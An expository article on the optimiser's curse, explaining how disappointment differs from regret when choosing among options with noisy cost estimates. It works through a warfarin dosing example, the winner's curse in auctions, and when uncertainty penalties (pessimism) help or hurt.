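# Penalising estimated costs by their uncertainty: the optimiser's curse and regret when choosing among noisy options

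## Choosing among options whose costs are only estimated

Decision makers often have to pick the cheapest of several options using only estimates of what each will cost. The option with the lowest estimate tends to cost more than estimated, because its estimate may be low by luck. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. A popular remedy is to add an allowance for unreliability to each estimate before comparing them. This sometimes leads to better choices, but in other problems it changes nothing or makes the choice worse.

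### A dose chosen from old records

Warfarin, a drug against blood clots, is hard to dose. Too little leaves the patient exposed to clots, too much can cause bleeding, and the right amount varies with age, weight, medical history and genes. *Optimization over Continuous and Multi-dimensional Decisions with Observational Data* (Bertsimas and McCord, 2018) uses warfarin dosing as a test case for choosing from past records. Each record holds a patient's characteristics, the dose the doctor gave and what happened next, but not what would have happened on another dose. In the second test case, a shop sets prices for five products and likewise sees demand only at the prices it charged.

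Someone must first decide what counts as a cost. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, the econometrician Manski (2026) points out that trials of drugs like warfarin have usually treated stroke as the main outcome and major bleeding as a secondary one, although a patient may suffer either, both or neither. He prefers to give each of these four outcomes a weight and multiply it by the outcome's probability. For example, a clinic might set the cost at 0 points for neither, 60 for a major bleed alone, 80 for a stroke alone and 100 for both. The *true cost* of dose i, written μ(i), is then the average cost if all patients like the one being treated took dose i.

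Suppose the clinic has records of 400 comparable patients on 35 mg a week, with 20 strokes and 20 major bleeds, and of 16 patients on 50 mg, with one stroke. The average costs, called the *estimated costs* and written μ̂(i), are (20 × 80 + 20 × 60) / 400 = 7 points for the lower dose and 80 / 16 = 5 points for the higher. The higher dose therefore appears better.

### Two ways for an estimate to be wrong

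One source of error is chance. Another sixteen patients on 50 mg might have had no strokes, or three, and the estimate would have been 0 or 15. The *variance* of an estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean over many such hypothetical samples, and the *standard error* is the square root of the variance. For a simple average, the standard error equals the standard deviation of a single patient's cost divided by the square root of the number of patients. In the clinic's records, that standard deviation is about 20 points at either dose, so the standard error is about 1 point for 35 mg and 5 points for 50 mg.

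A *confidence interval* is a range computed from the data by a method that contains the quantity being estimated in a stated share of repetitions of the study. A range of two standard errors either side of the estimate is roughly a 95% interval. For 35 mg the interval runs from 5 to 9, and for 50 mg from −5 to 15. Costs cannot be negative here, so the lower limit of −5 shows that the formula is crude with sixteen patients and one stroke.

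The other source of error is *bias*, the difference between the mean of the estimate over repetitions and the true cost. An estimate is *unbiased* if this difference is zero. Suppose doctors gave 50 mg mainly to heavy patients (Bertsimas and McCord simulate doctors who dose by body-mass index), but the current patient is slight. The average cost recorded for that dose then mostly reflects heavy patients, and more records of the same kind make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Manski holds that errors that remain however much data is collected are often more severe than sampling imprecision, and that clinical researchers appreciate them less.

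A *bias bound* is an upper limit on the size of this error. Bertsimas and McCord compute theirs from how far the averaged records lie from the case at hand, assuming that the records contain every factor that influenced both the dose and the outcome. That is a large assumption in a hospital, where doctors might give 50 mg only to patients who look robust and not record that judgement. No bound computed from the records would account for the resulting bias.

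### Regret and disappointment

Write î for the option that the decision maker chooses and i* for the option with the lowest true cost. Two quantities measure how the choice went:

- *Regret* = μ(î) − μ(i*), the true cost of the chosen option minus that of the best one.
- *Disappointment* = μ(î) − μ̂(î), the true cost of the chosen option minus its own estimate.

Let the true costs, which the clinic cannot see, be 8 points for 35 mg and 11 for 50 mg.

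- Choosing 50 mg gives regret 11 − 8 = 3 and disappointment 11 − 5 = 6.
- Choosing 35 mg gives regret 8 − 8 = 0 and disappointment 8 − 7 = 1.

So the clinic can make the best possible choice and still be disappointed. It can also suffer regret without disappointment. Suppose its estimate for 35 mg had been exactly right, but it had passed over a third dose with a true cost of 6 because that dose's estimate was 12. It would then have a regret of 2 and no disappointment. The clinic can detect disappointment by comparing the estimated cost of its chosen dose with the actual cost, but it usually can't detect regret because it doesn't observe the costs of the doses it didn't choose.

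A correction can eliminate disappointment without reducing regret. If the clinic adds 6 points to both estimates, they become 13 and 11. Its disappointment drops from 6 to 0, but it still picks 50 mg, so its regret is still 3.

Disappointment matters in its own right to anyone who has to budget. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a newsvendor, a seller of perishable goods, who can overrun a budget and face financial distress when the true cost exceeds the estimate. That paper and *From Data to Decisions* (2017) use "out-of-sample disappointment" for the probability that the true expected cost exceeds the estimate, whereas disappointment as defined above is an amount. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that works with values instead of costs, uses "postdecision surprise" for the realised value minus the estimate, so a negative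 surprise there corresponds to a positive disappointment here.

Both quantities depend on which patients are in the records, so theorists usually study their expected size over repeated data sets. With two options, expected regret is the probability of picking the wrong one times the gap in true cost. Manski applies this to a melanoma trial that compared surgical removal of lymph nodes with observation. The trial's designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a survival difference of 5 percentage points, or an expected regret of 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. The trial enrolled 1,939 patients, but Manski and Aleksey Tetenov calculated that 488 would have been enough to keep expected regret to that level, with an allowance for the surgery's main side effect.

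### The plain rule and the penalised rule

The *plain rule* is to choose the option with the lowest estimated cost:

î = arg min over i of μ̂(i)

"Arg min" means the option for which the quantity after it is smallest. Choosing the option with the lowest estimated cost is also called predicted-cost minimisation, greedy choice or "empirical best".

The *penalised rule* is to choose the option with the lowest total of estimate, width and bias bound:

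î = arg min over i of [ μ̂(i) + w(i) + b(i) ]

Here w(i) is the *width*, which is how far the estimate may plausibly be from its mean by chance, usually a multiple of the standard error, and b(i) is the bias bound. Suppose the width is two standard errors and the bias bounds are 1 point and 3 points.

| Weekly dose | Records | Estimate | Width | Bias bound | Penalised total | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
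| 35 mg | 400 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| 50 mg | 16 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 18 | 11 |

The plain rule leads to 50 mg and the penalised rule to 35 mg, which is the better dose given the true costs in the last column. If the true cost of 50 mg had been 4, the same records would still have led to the same choices, but with a regret of 4 for the penalised rule and none for the plain rule.

Much of the literature uses values or rewards, where more is better, instead of costs. If an option's value is minus its cost, a penalty added to the cost becomes a penalty subtracted from the value. The option with the lowest upper bound on cost is therefore also the one with the highest lower bound on value, as Bertsimas and McCord note. This is why the penalised rule is often called LCB, for lower confidence bound, or simply "pessimism". The opposite rule, UCB, for upper confidence bound, chooses the option with the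 highest upper bound on value. In terms of cost, UCB subtracts the width instead of adding it.

### Why the records cover some options and not others

If every option had the same width and the same bias bound, both rules would always select the same option. The penalty matters only because estimates differ in reliability, as they nearly always do when they come from records of real decisions. Doctors, for example, prescribe the dose they think best, so most records are close to the customary dose and few are far from it.

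Jiang and Xie (2025) discuss this as *coverage* in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, a survey of methods for learning decision strategies from logged data. In the simplest case, the error bound for a new strategy grows with the square root of C/n, where n is the number of records and C is the largest ratio between how often the new strategy picks an action and how often the old one did. The clinic has 416 records, of which 16 are for 50 mg. For a strategy of always giving 50 mg, C is 416/16 = 26 and C/n is 26/416 = 1/16, the same as if the clinic had only 16 records, all for that dose.

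In the extreme case, an option has no records at all. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) considers trials that tested only a few of the feasible dose levels. The untested doses have no observed average, so any estimate for them must rely on an assumption, which in this paper is that benefits and side effects never decrease as the dose rises.

### One choice from fixed data, or many choices that add to it

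Everything so far concerns *fixed data*, meaning that the records are complete, the clinic chooses once, and it learns the result too late to use it. If the clinic will instead treat a thousand more patients and learn from each, uncertainty about an option becomes a reason to try it. Trying 50 mg on some of them may lose 3 points per patient for a while, but if the dose turns out to be better, every later patient gains.

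Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study a case between these two situations. The decision maker starts with old data and then chooses over a number of further rounds, and regret is summed over those rounds. Suppose the old data cover every option well except one. If there is only one further round, UCB picks the unexplored option even when some of the known options are good. Over many rounds, LCB may never try a good option that has few records. The penalised rule is therefore a rule for fixed data, and the success of optimism in repeated problems is not an argument against using it there.

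### Worst-case regret and average regret

A rule's expected regret depends on the unknown true costs, so comparing rules requires a way to summarise regret across the possible costs. One such summary is *worst-case regret*, a rule's largest expected regret over a stated class of problems. A *minimax* rule makes worst-case regret as small as possible. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) use the class of all problems with a given number of records for each option, mean rewards between 0 and 1, and noise without heavy tails. Analysts have explicit minimax-regret rules for very few problems, according to *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025).

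Minimising worst-case regret can lead to a different choice from minimising worst-case cost. Suppose an old treatment has a known cost of 10 and a new one has a cost somewhere between 2 and 11. Minimising worst-case cost favours the old treatment, since 10 is less than 11. Minimising worst-case regret favours the new one, because the old treatment could cost up to 8 more than the new, while the new could cost at most 1 more than the old. The penalised rule compares upper limits on cost, so it resembles minimising worst-case cost. Its caution does not imply that it also keeps regret low, which needs a separate proof.

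The alternative is *average regret*, or Bayesian regret, which is expected regret averaged over problems drawn from a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes which true costs are plausible before the data arrive. Average regret equals the average true cost of the chosen option minus the average true cost of the best option. The choice of rule doesn't affect the second term, so a rule that minimises average cost also minimises average regret, as *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems* (2026) shows in general form. However, the answer is only as good as the prior.

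In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) hold the data fixed as well. They let the truth vary according to the posterior and look for the level that regret will stay below with high probability. Their "Bayesian regret" is therefore a high quantile of regret, not its mean, and results about it do not carry over to average regret without further argument.

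### Caution about estimates is not dislike of risk

Xiao and colleagues mention that the pessimistic rule is also called a "risk-adverse strategy". The label is misleading because the penalised rule responds to uncertainty about an option's average cost, whereas *risk aversion* ordinarily means a dislike of variable outcomes, such as preferring a certain cost of 10 to an even chance of 0 or 20.

*Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) distinguishes between uncertainty from the particular sample the decision maker happened to draw and uncertainty from the randomness of the outcomes themselves. At the clinic, a single patient's cost has a standard deviation of about 20 points, so the standard error of the average is about 1 with 400 records and would be about 0.1 with 40,000. More records shrink the standard error towards zero but don't change the next patient's chance of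 a stroke. A risk-averse doctor would still care about the spread in individual costs, which a penalty for estimation error would no longer reflect. An estimate may also be badly off when the outcome isn't random, as when a contractor's fee is a single fixed sum that the client has only guessed at.

Penalising uncertainty is easy to confuse with risk aversion because the standard error depends on the spread of outcomes. If two options have the same number of records, the one with more variable outcomes gets the larger penalty. Someone who does dislike risk should include that in the cost function, for example by raising the points for the gravest outcomes, and then estimate the average of the new costs. Someone who cares only about average cost should penalise uncertainty only if doing so lowers regret.

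## The optimiser's curse: why the chosen option tends to cost more than its estimate

Two decision analysts at Duke University, Smith and Winkler, named the optimiser's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They considered consultants who estimate the value of each of a client's alternatives and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The estimates contain errors because such a study might cost $50,000, while working out the true values might cost millions. Smith and Winkler showed that the recommended alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if no single estimate is biased.

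Their results also hold for costs, with the same numbers. The chosen option is then the one with the lowest estimated cost instead of the highest estimated value, and disappointment is the amount by which its true cost exceeds the estimate.

A client usually sees only the chosen option's final cost, which also depends on luck after the decision, so one overrun is weak evidence of the curse. Over many decisions the luck averages out and the expected disappointment remains.

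### The proof

In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) proves the result from two inequalities. As before, î is the chosen option and i* is the option with the lowest true cost.

1. No option truly costs less than the best one, so μ(î) ≥ μ(i*). Subtracting μ̂(î) from both sides gives μ(î) − μ̂(î) ≥ μ(i*) − μ̂(î).
2. No option has a lower estimate than the chosen one, so μ̂(î) ≤ μ̂(i*). It follows that μ(i*) − μ̂(î) ≥ μ(i*) − μ̂(i*).
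3. Joining the two gives μ(î) − μ̂(î) ≥ μ(i*) − μ̂(i*). In every possible data set, disappointment is at least as large as the amount by which the best option's own estimate falls short of its true cost.
4. Now average over data sets. The true costs alone determine i*, so it is the same option every time. If its estimate is unbiased, the right-hand side averages to zero, and expected disappointment is zero or more.

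Only step 4 requires an unbiased estimate, and only for the best option. The errors need not be normal, independent or equally large. Expected disappointment is strictly positive whenever another option has a chance of getting a lower estimate than the best option, because the second inequality is then sometimes strict.

If the analyst overestimates the best option's cost by 2 points on average, Step 4 of the proof guarantees only that expected disappointment is at least −2, so overestimates can hide the curse.

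### Why unbiased estimates give a biased result

Every estimate can be right on average while the chosen one is too low on average, because the choice depends on the errors in the estimates. A commenter on a blog post about the curse by the statistician Andrew Gelman first thought this broke the rule that averaging conditional averages gives the overall average, but then realised that the chosen option is itself random.

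A small example, adapted from one of Smith and Winkler's, makes this concrete. Options A and B both have a true cost of 10. Each estimate is either 8 or 12 with equal probability, independently of the other, and the decision maker tosses a coin if they tie. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Chosen option | Its estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | either | 8 |
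| 8 | 12 | A | 8 |
| 12 | 8 | B | 8 |
| 12 | 12 | either | 12 |

The estimate for A averages 10 over the four cases, which equals A's true cost. But it averages 9 when the decision maker chooses A and 11 when the decision maker chooses B, because high estimates for A mostly lead to B being chosen. The same is true of B, so the chosen estimate averages 9 and expected disappointment is 1.

An unbiased estimate is right on average for an option fixed in advance, but not necessarily for an option chosen because of that estimate. One way to avoid this problem is to get two independent estimates of each option, as in *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), then choose by the first and budget by the second. Errors in the second estimate don't affect the choice, so in the example the second estimate averages 10 for whichever option is chosen.

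If both estimates must come from the same records, keeping some for the second leaves fewer for making the choice. The clinic in the warfarin example has 16 patients on 50 mg. If it kept eight of them for the second estimate, the standard error of the first would rise from 5 points to about 7, making its choice of dose less reliable.

### More options, more disappointment

Smith and Winkler simulated choices among options with equal true costs and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Expected disappointment was 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. It is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so a clinic that compared ten equally good doses with a standard error of 5 points each should expect a disappointment of 7.7 points.

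Disappointment grows with the number of options because each one adds another chance of an estimate that is far too low. The lowest estimate is above the true cost only if all the estimates are. With symmetric errors, the chance of that is 1 in 4 for two options, 1 in 8 for three and about 1 in 1,000 for ten. The growth slows because a new option matters only if its estimate is lower than all the others. The second option adds 0.56 to expected disappointment and the tenth only 0.06. With thirty options the total is about 2, a figure that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

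Smith and Winkler call equal true costs "in a sense, the worst possible case". Disappointment equals the amount by which the analyst underestimated the chosen option's cost, so it can never exceed the largest underestimate among all the options. The plain rule selects the option with the largest underestimate when the true costs are equal, but when they differ it may select an option with a low true cost even though the analyst underestimated another by more.

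### Differences in true cost, and a correction

To show the effect of such differences, Smith and Winkler spaced the true costs of three options a distance Δ apart and kept the same errors. Their original figures for expected disappointment were wrong. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, put this down to an error in their simulation and published new ones:

| Distance Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment, corrected | As printed in 2006 |
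|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Disappointment still falls as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the paper suggested. At Δ = 1 the decision maker picks the best option almost three times in four, but should still expect a disappointment of about half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim reprinted the old numbers in 2019.

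If one option is so much cheaper that it always wins, estimation errors don't affect the choice, so the estimate for the chosen option is unbiased. When the options' costs are closer, errors more often determine which one is chosen.

Smith and Winkler do not describe their error, but the printed figures match the average amount by which the lowest estimate falls below the true cost of the *best* option, which is 0.22 at Δ = 1 and 0.05 at Δ = 2. Disappointment is the gap between that estimate and the true cost of the *chosen* option, which is sometimes higher. The two measures differ by the expected regret, about 0.32 at Δ = 1 and 0.16 at Δ = 2.

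### Correlated errors and unequal precision

So far the errors have been independent, but in practice estimates often share an input. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for an oil field that all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there. An error in that estimate shifts the figures for all the plans together and does little to change their order.

In the example with estimates of 8 or 12, perfect positive correlation means that both estimates are 8 or both are 12. The chosen estimate then averages 10, and the expected disappointment is zero. With perfect negative correlation, one estimate is always 8, so the decision maker is always disappointed by 2. If the estimates are independent, the expected disappointment is 1.

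For two options with normal errors, one formula covers all these effects. Let δ be the gap between the true costs, and let s be the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates. Then

expected disappointment = s × φ(δ/s)

where φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at x. To derive it, start from the cheaper option, whose error averages zero. The decision maker switches to the dearer one only when the difference between the two errors is large enough to overcome δ, and the switch changes the error in the accepted estimate by that difference. Averaging the change over the cases in which a switch occurs gives the formula.

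If the standard errors are σ₁ and σ₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. With σ₁ = σ₂ = 1, ρ = 0 and δ = 0, the formula gives 0.56, as in the simulation. The result is lower when δ is larger, and also when ρ is larger, because a larger ρ makes s smaller.

The clinic's two doses have true costs of 8 and 11 points and standard errors of 1 and 5. If the errors are normal and independent, s is √26, or about 5.1, and the expected disappointment is about 1.7 points. Nearly all of it comes from 50 mg, the dose with few records. The clinic would choose that dose in about 28% of possible data sets, with an average disappointment of about 6 points. When it chose 35 mg, the average disappointment would be only about 0.1 points.

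Each option contributes to the expected disappointment in proportion to the variance of its estimate, here 25 to 1. A low estimate for a poorly documented option is much more likely to be due to luck than an equally low estimate for a well-documented one, which is the intuition behind a penalty that grows with the standard error.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Economists who studied investment noticed the effect decades before it had this name. Brown (1974) discussed it in the *Journal of Finance*, in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates*, and Smidt made the same point a few years later. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, sums up their point that forecasts for adopted projects look too optimistic because firms turn down the projects with low forecasts.

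Rasmusen explains this as *regression to the mean*. A project can look unusually profitable because it is good or because the forecaster erred in its favour. Usually both play a part, so a second, independent forecast would tend to be less favourable. Projects that look unusually bad tend to be better than their forecasts, but firms reject them and never find out.

Managers tend to distrust forecasts. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey of financial officers at large American firms, 80% of whom thought proposals for new projects overstated revenue. Many blamed deliberate exaggeration or inexperience. Both may well happen, but officers mostly see the results of projects their firm adopted, and selection alone could have given them the same impression.

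The term "postdecision surprise" comes from a 1984 article by Harrison and March. Smith and Winkler adopted it and added the general theorem and a remedy, a Bayesian adjustment that moves each estimate towards a prior mean.

### The winner's curse in auctions

The winner's curse, a better-known relative of the optimiser's curse, comes from the oil industry. Ed Capen told AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists, that Atlantic Refining won nearly every tract it bid for at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. The company had overbid, and its budget suffered for a couple of years. Capen worked on the problem for the company with two colleagues, Clapp and Campbell, and their 1971 article introduced the term "winner's curse".

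Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, describes the mechanism. Several companies bid for a tract that is worth the same to all of them (a *common-value auction*), and each has its own unbiased estimate of that worth. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most and win, and its estimate is probably too high. It may then lose money because it paid more than the tract is worth, or make a smaller profit than it expected. Thaler counts both as forms of the curse, and the second is disappointment in the sense used here. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) used a mathematical model to confirm that winners tend to have overestimated the prize, under more general conditions than Capen and colleagues had considered.

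There is good laboratory evidence that bidders make this mistake. In an experiment by Bazerman and Samuelson that Thaler reports, business students bid in 48 auctions for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. Their guesses averaged $5.13, well below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost about $2 on average.

Evidence from real auctions is harder to interpret. One study in Thaler's review found that buyers lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 Gulf leases sold between 1954 and 1969. Another study of the same sales used a lower discount rate and different assumptions about prices, and found that the firms had made money. Even so, 12 of the 18 firms or groups of firms in that study would have earned more by bidding less.

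The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse are nearly the same statistically. A common-value auction resembles Smith and Winkler's case of equal true values, except that many companies estimate the value of one tract instead of one analyst estimating the values of many options. But the decisions differ in several ways.

First, the bidder's estimate affects the price. An oil company that overestimates a tract's value may pay too much for it, whereas a clinic that underestimates the cost of a dose does not make the dose any worse. A builder who wins a fixed-price contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost, and the builder bears the loss. When a client instead picks the cheapest plan from in-house estimates, the client bears the loss.

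Second, a bidder who lowers every bid changes what they win. At Atlantic, geologists, geophysicists and bid analysts each made an allowance for overbidding without knowing that the others had, and the bids came out so low that the company bought nothing. But an analyst who raises every cost estimate by the same amount, like the clinic that added 6 points, still picks the same option.

Third, a bidder faces rivals whose estimates are hidden, whereas in the optimiser's problem there are no rivals and the analyst can see all the estimates. Thaler explains that having more rivals is a reason to bid higher, to win, but also a reason to bid lower, because beating many others is a stronger sign of having overestimated. If all bidders are rational, they allow for this and the winner's curse does not occur. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, small groups made about 65% of the profit that theory predicts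 for rational bidders. Groups of six or seven lost 88 cents per auction when they should have made $4.68, because people bid more aggressively as the number of rivals rose.

### Evaluating a decision and making it

In *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, the statisticians Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007) independently reached much the same result as Smith and Winkler. They imagine a study of two methods of teaching mathematics in many school districts. The planners intend to use the better method in each district and want to know what average test score this would produce nationally.

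Here higher is better, so the planners take the larger of two estimated scores in each district. The larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. Sampling error does not bias the average, but it tends to make the gap look larger than it is. For example, if the two methods work equally well in a district, the true gap is zero but the estimated gap is almost always positive. The planners therefore expect too much from the policy. Adding districts does not remove this bias, because it has the same sign in each one and so does not cancel out.

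Rogard and colleagues treat choosing a method and predicting its score as separate problems, each with its own measure of error. Their measure of bias compares the larger estimate with the true score of the better method, whichever method the planners picked. It therefore leaves out regret, as do the figures that Smith and Winkler printed by mistake.

Gelman (2026) stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the curse is a mistake in evaluating decisions, not in making them. Anyone who takes the estimates of the chosen options at face value will expect too much from them. The proof supports this reading, because it compares the chosen option's true cost with its estimate and does not show that a different rule would have chosen better. When all the true costs are equal, expected disappointment is at its largest, but regret is zero because no other choice could have cost less. Whether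 the errors that cause disappointment also lead to a worse choice depends on how the true costs differ and how precise each estimate is.

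## When the curse turns into regret

An estimation error does harm only if it leads the decision maker to a worse option. The clinic underestimated the cost of 50 mg by 6 points, but it lost only 3 points by choosing that dose, because the true cost was 11 for 50 mg and 8 for 35 mg. If both doses had truly cost 11, the clinic would have been just as disappointed but would have lost nothing.

### An identity that links regret and disappointment

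Regret is μ(î) − μ(i*). Adding and subtracting the estimates for the two options splits it into three parts:

regret = [μ(î) − μ̂(î)] + [μ̂(î) − μ̂(i*)] + [μ̂(i*) − μ(i*)]

The estimates cancel, so the equation holds for every rule and every data set. The parts are, in order:

- *Disappointment*.
- The *estimate gap*, which is the chosen option's estimate minus the best option's estimate. Under the plain rule it is never positive, because no option has a lower estimate than the chosen one.
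- The *best option's error*, which is its estimate minus its true cost. It averages zero over data sets if that estimate is unbiased.

Three cases from the clinic show how the parts add up. In the last one, the clinic correctly estimates the cost of 35 mg at 8 but passes over a third dose, whose cost it estimates at 12 when the true cost is 6.

| Choice | Disappointment | Estimate gap | Best option's error | Regret |
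|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg, when 35 mg is best | 6 | −2 | −1 | 3 |
| 35 mg, when 35 mg is best | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 35 mg, when the third dose is best | 0 | −4 | 6 | 2 |

Under the plain rule, if the estimate for the best option is unbiased, that option's error averages to zero across data sets. The estimate gap cannot raise the total, so expected regret lies between zero and expected disappointment.

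Both conditions matter. If the clinic had tried the third dose mainly on its sickest patients, the estimate of 12 would reflect bias rather than bad luck, and the clinic would keep passing over a good dose without being disappointed. The estimate gap can be positive under the penalised rule, because the rule may reject the option with the lowest estimate, and expected regret can then exceed expected disappointment.

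Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, derive the same split for problems with many successive decisions, where each part becomes a sum over the steps. They call disappointment "spurious correlation", because the choice and the errors depend on the same data. They call the best option's error "intrinsic uncertainty" and the estimate gap "optimization error". Ben-Haim calls disappointment "regret", so his theorem that expected "regret" is never negative is the optimiser's curse, not a result about the loss from a poor choice.

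### How much of the disappointment is regret

If the clinic compares three equally good doses, each estimated with a standard error of 5 points, it should expect a disappointment of about 4.2 points, but its regret is zero whichever dose it picks.

Jin and colleagues use a similar example, in which every action has an average reward of zero and one action is tried only once in the data. Its estimate can easily be the highest by luck. The disappointment is then large, but there is still no regret. Regret appears in the variant they illustrate with a diagram, where the rarely tried action is truly worse than the best one.

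Once the true costs differ, part of the disappointment becomes regret. The example by Smith and Winkler with three options a distance Δ apart shows how much. Their incorrect figures from 2006 match the average amount by which the lowest estimate falls below the best option's true cost, so subtracting them from the corrected figures gives the expected regret:

| Distance Δ | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
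|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 |

As the options move apart, regret first rises and then falls, because each mistake causes more regret but mistakes go from common to rare. Regret makes up about a third of the disappointment at Δ = 0.4 and about three quarters at Δ = 2.

For two options with normal errors there is an exact formula, which Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give for experiments that compare two treatments. Let δ again be the gap in true cost and s the standard deviation of the difference between the two estimates. Then

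expected regret = δ × Φ(−δ/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The factor Φ(−δ/s) is the chance that the worse option gets the lower estimate. At the clinic δ is 3 and s is about 5.1, so expected regret is 3 × 0.28, or about 0.8 points. That is roughly half the expected disappointment of 1.7 points.

The formula also implies that expected regret is at most about 0.17 times s, which it reaches when δ is about 0.75 times s. For the clinic, the maximum is 0.87 points, at a gap of 3.8 points, so its actual gap of 3 points is close to the worst case.

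### Better forecasts, same choice

Berman and colleagues stress that regret depends only on which option the decision maker picks, not on its estimate. They tested several ways of correcting a winner's estimate. One is the *bootstrap*, which resamples the original records many times to estimate how much better selection makes the winner look, and then subtracts that amount. The analyst still picks the winner by the original estimates, so the correction leaves regret unchanged.

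Other corrections increase regret. Splitting the records in half, using one half to choose and the other to forecast, multiplies s by √2. At the clinic this would raise expected regret from about 0.83 points to 1.02.

In simulations with equal numbers of people on each treatment, Berman and colleagues found that the plain rule gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed. For an unbiased forecast of the winner's performance, they preferred *cross-fitting* unless the difference was large. In cross-fitting, one half of the data is used to choose and the other to estimate, then the halves are swapped and the two results averaged. A clinic can combine the two methods by choosing the dose with all its records and correcting the forecast afterwards.

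### Why equal widths cancel

An option's whole penalty is p(i) = w(i) + b(i). If p(i) is the same for every option, adding it to the estimated costs doesn't change their order, so the penalised rule picks the same option as the plain rule, however large the penalty.

Xiao and colleagues note that rules that add or subtract a fixed multiple of 1/√n, where n is an option's number of observations, reduce to the plain rule when all options have the same n. This holds for both optimistic and pessimistic rules. If the amount added or subtracted depends on the standard error, the options' outcomes must also be equally variable.

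For the penalty to change the choice, some other option j must make up for its higher estimate with a smaller penalty:

p(î) − p(j) > μ̂(j) − μ̂(î)

where î is the plain rule's choice. The clinic's estimates differ by only 2 points, while its standard errors are 5 and 1. Even without bias bounds, any width above half a standard error is enough to switch the choice from 50 mg to 35 mg, because 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2.

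Regret remains even when the estimates are equally uncertain. If the clinic's 416 patients had been split evenly between the two doses, both standard errors would be about 1.4 points, and equal penalties could not affect the choice. Expected regret would be about 0.19 points, much less than the 0.83 from the lopsided records. Only more data or outside knowledge could lower it further.

The penalty can therefore change a choice only if some estimates are more reliable than others, but the change may not be an improvement. If all the options have the same true cost, choosing a different one doesn't affect regret. If the poorly documented option is actually cheaper, the penalty makes the clinic more likely to reject it.

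In the clinic example, suppose the true cost of 50 mg is equally likely to be 3 points higher or 3 points lower than that of 35 mg, and the errors are normal and unbiased. With a width of two standard errors, expected regret is 0.05 points if 50 mg has the higher cost and 2.5 points if it has the lower cost. The average over the two cases is about 1.3 points, compared with 0.8 for the plain rule.

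### One known option and several noisy rivals

The balance changes when many noisy options compete with a reliable one. In the following example, adapted from Bertsimas and McCord, the decision maker knows the cost of one option exactly and has a single noisy estimate for each of k rivals. (In their version the number of rivals and the number of trials grow together.) There are two equally likely states:

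- *Rivals dearer*: the known option costs 0 and every rival costs 1.
- *Rivals cheaper*: the known option costs 1 and every rival costs 0.

Each rival's estimate equals its true cost plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The penalised rule adds c standard errors to each estimate, so it adds c to every rival's estimate and nothing to the known option's. A wrong choice always produces a regret of 1, so expected regret equals the probability of choosing wrongly.

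If the rivals are dearer, the rule errs when at least one rival's total falls below 0. With Z for the rival's error, this requires 1 + Z + c < 0, or Z < −(1 + c). A single rival avoids this with probability Φ(1 + c), and all k avoid it with probability Φ(1 + c)^k. Expected regret in this state is

1 − Φ(1 + c)^k

If the rivals are cheaper, the rule errs only when every rival's total is above 1. For a single rival this requires Z + c > 1, or Z > 1 − c, which has probability Φ(c − 1). Expected regret in this state is

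Φ(c − 1)^k

Average regret is half the sum of the two. With one rival and no penalty, it is ½ × [(1 − 0.841) + 0.159] = 0.159. With ten rivals, 0.841 becomes 0.841¹⁰, or 0.178, and 0.159 becomes 0.159¹⁰, which is practically zero, so average regret rises to ½ × (1 − 0.178) = 0.411.

| Rivals (k) | Penalty (c) | Regret if rivals are dearer | Regret if rivals are cheaper | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
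| 1 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.500 | 0.261 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 | 0.841 | 0.421 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.411 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.206 | 0.001 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.013 | 0.178 | 0.096 |

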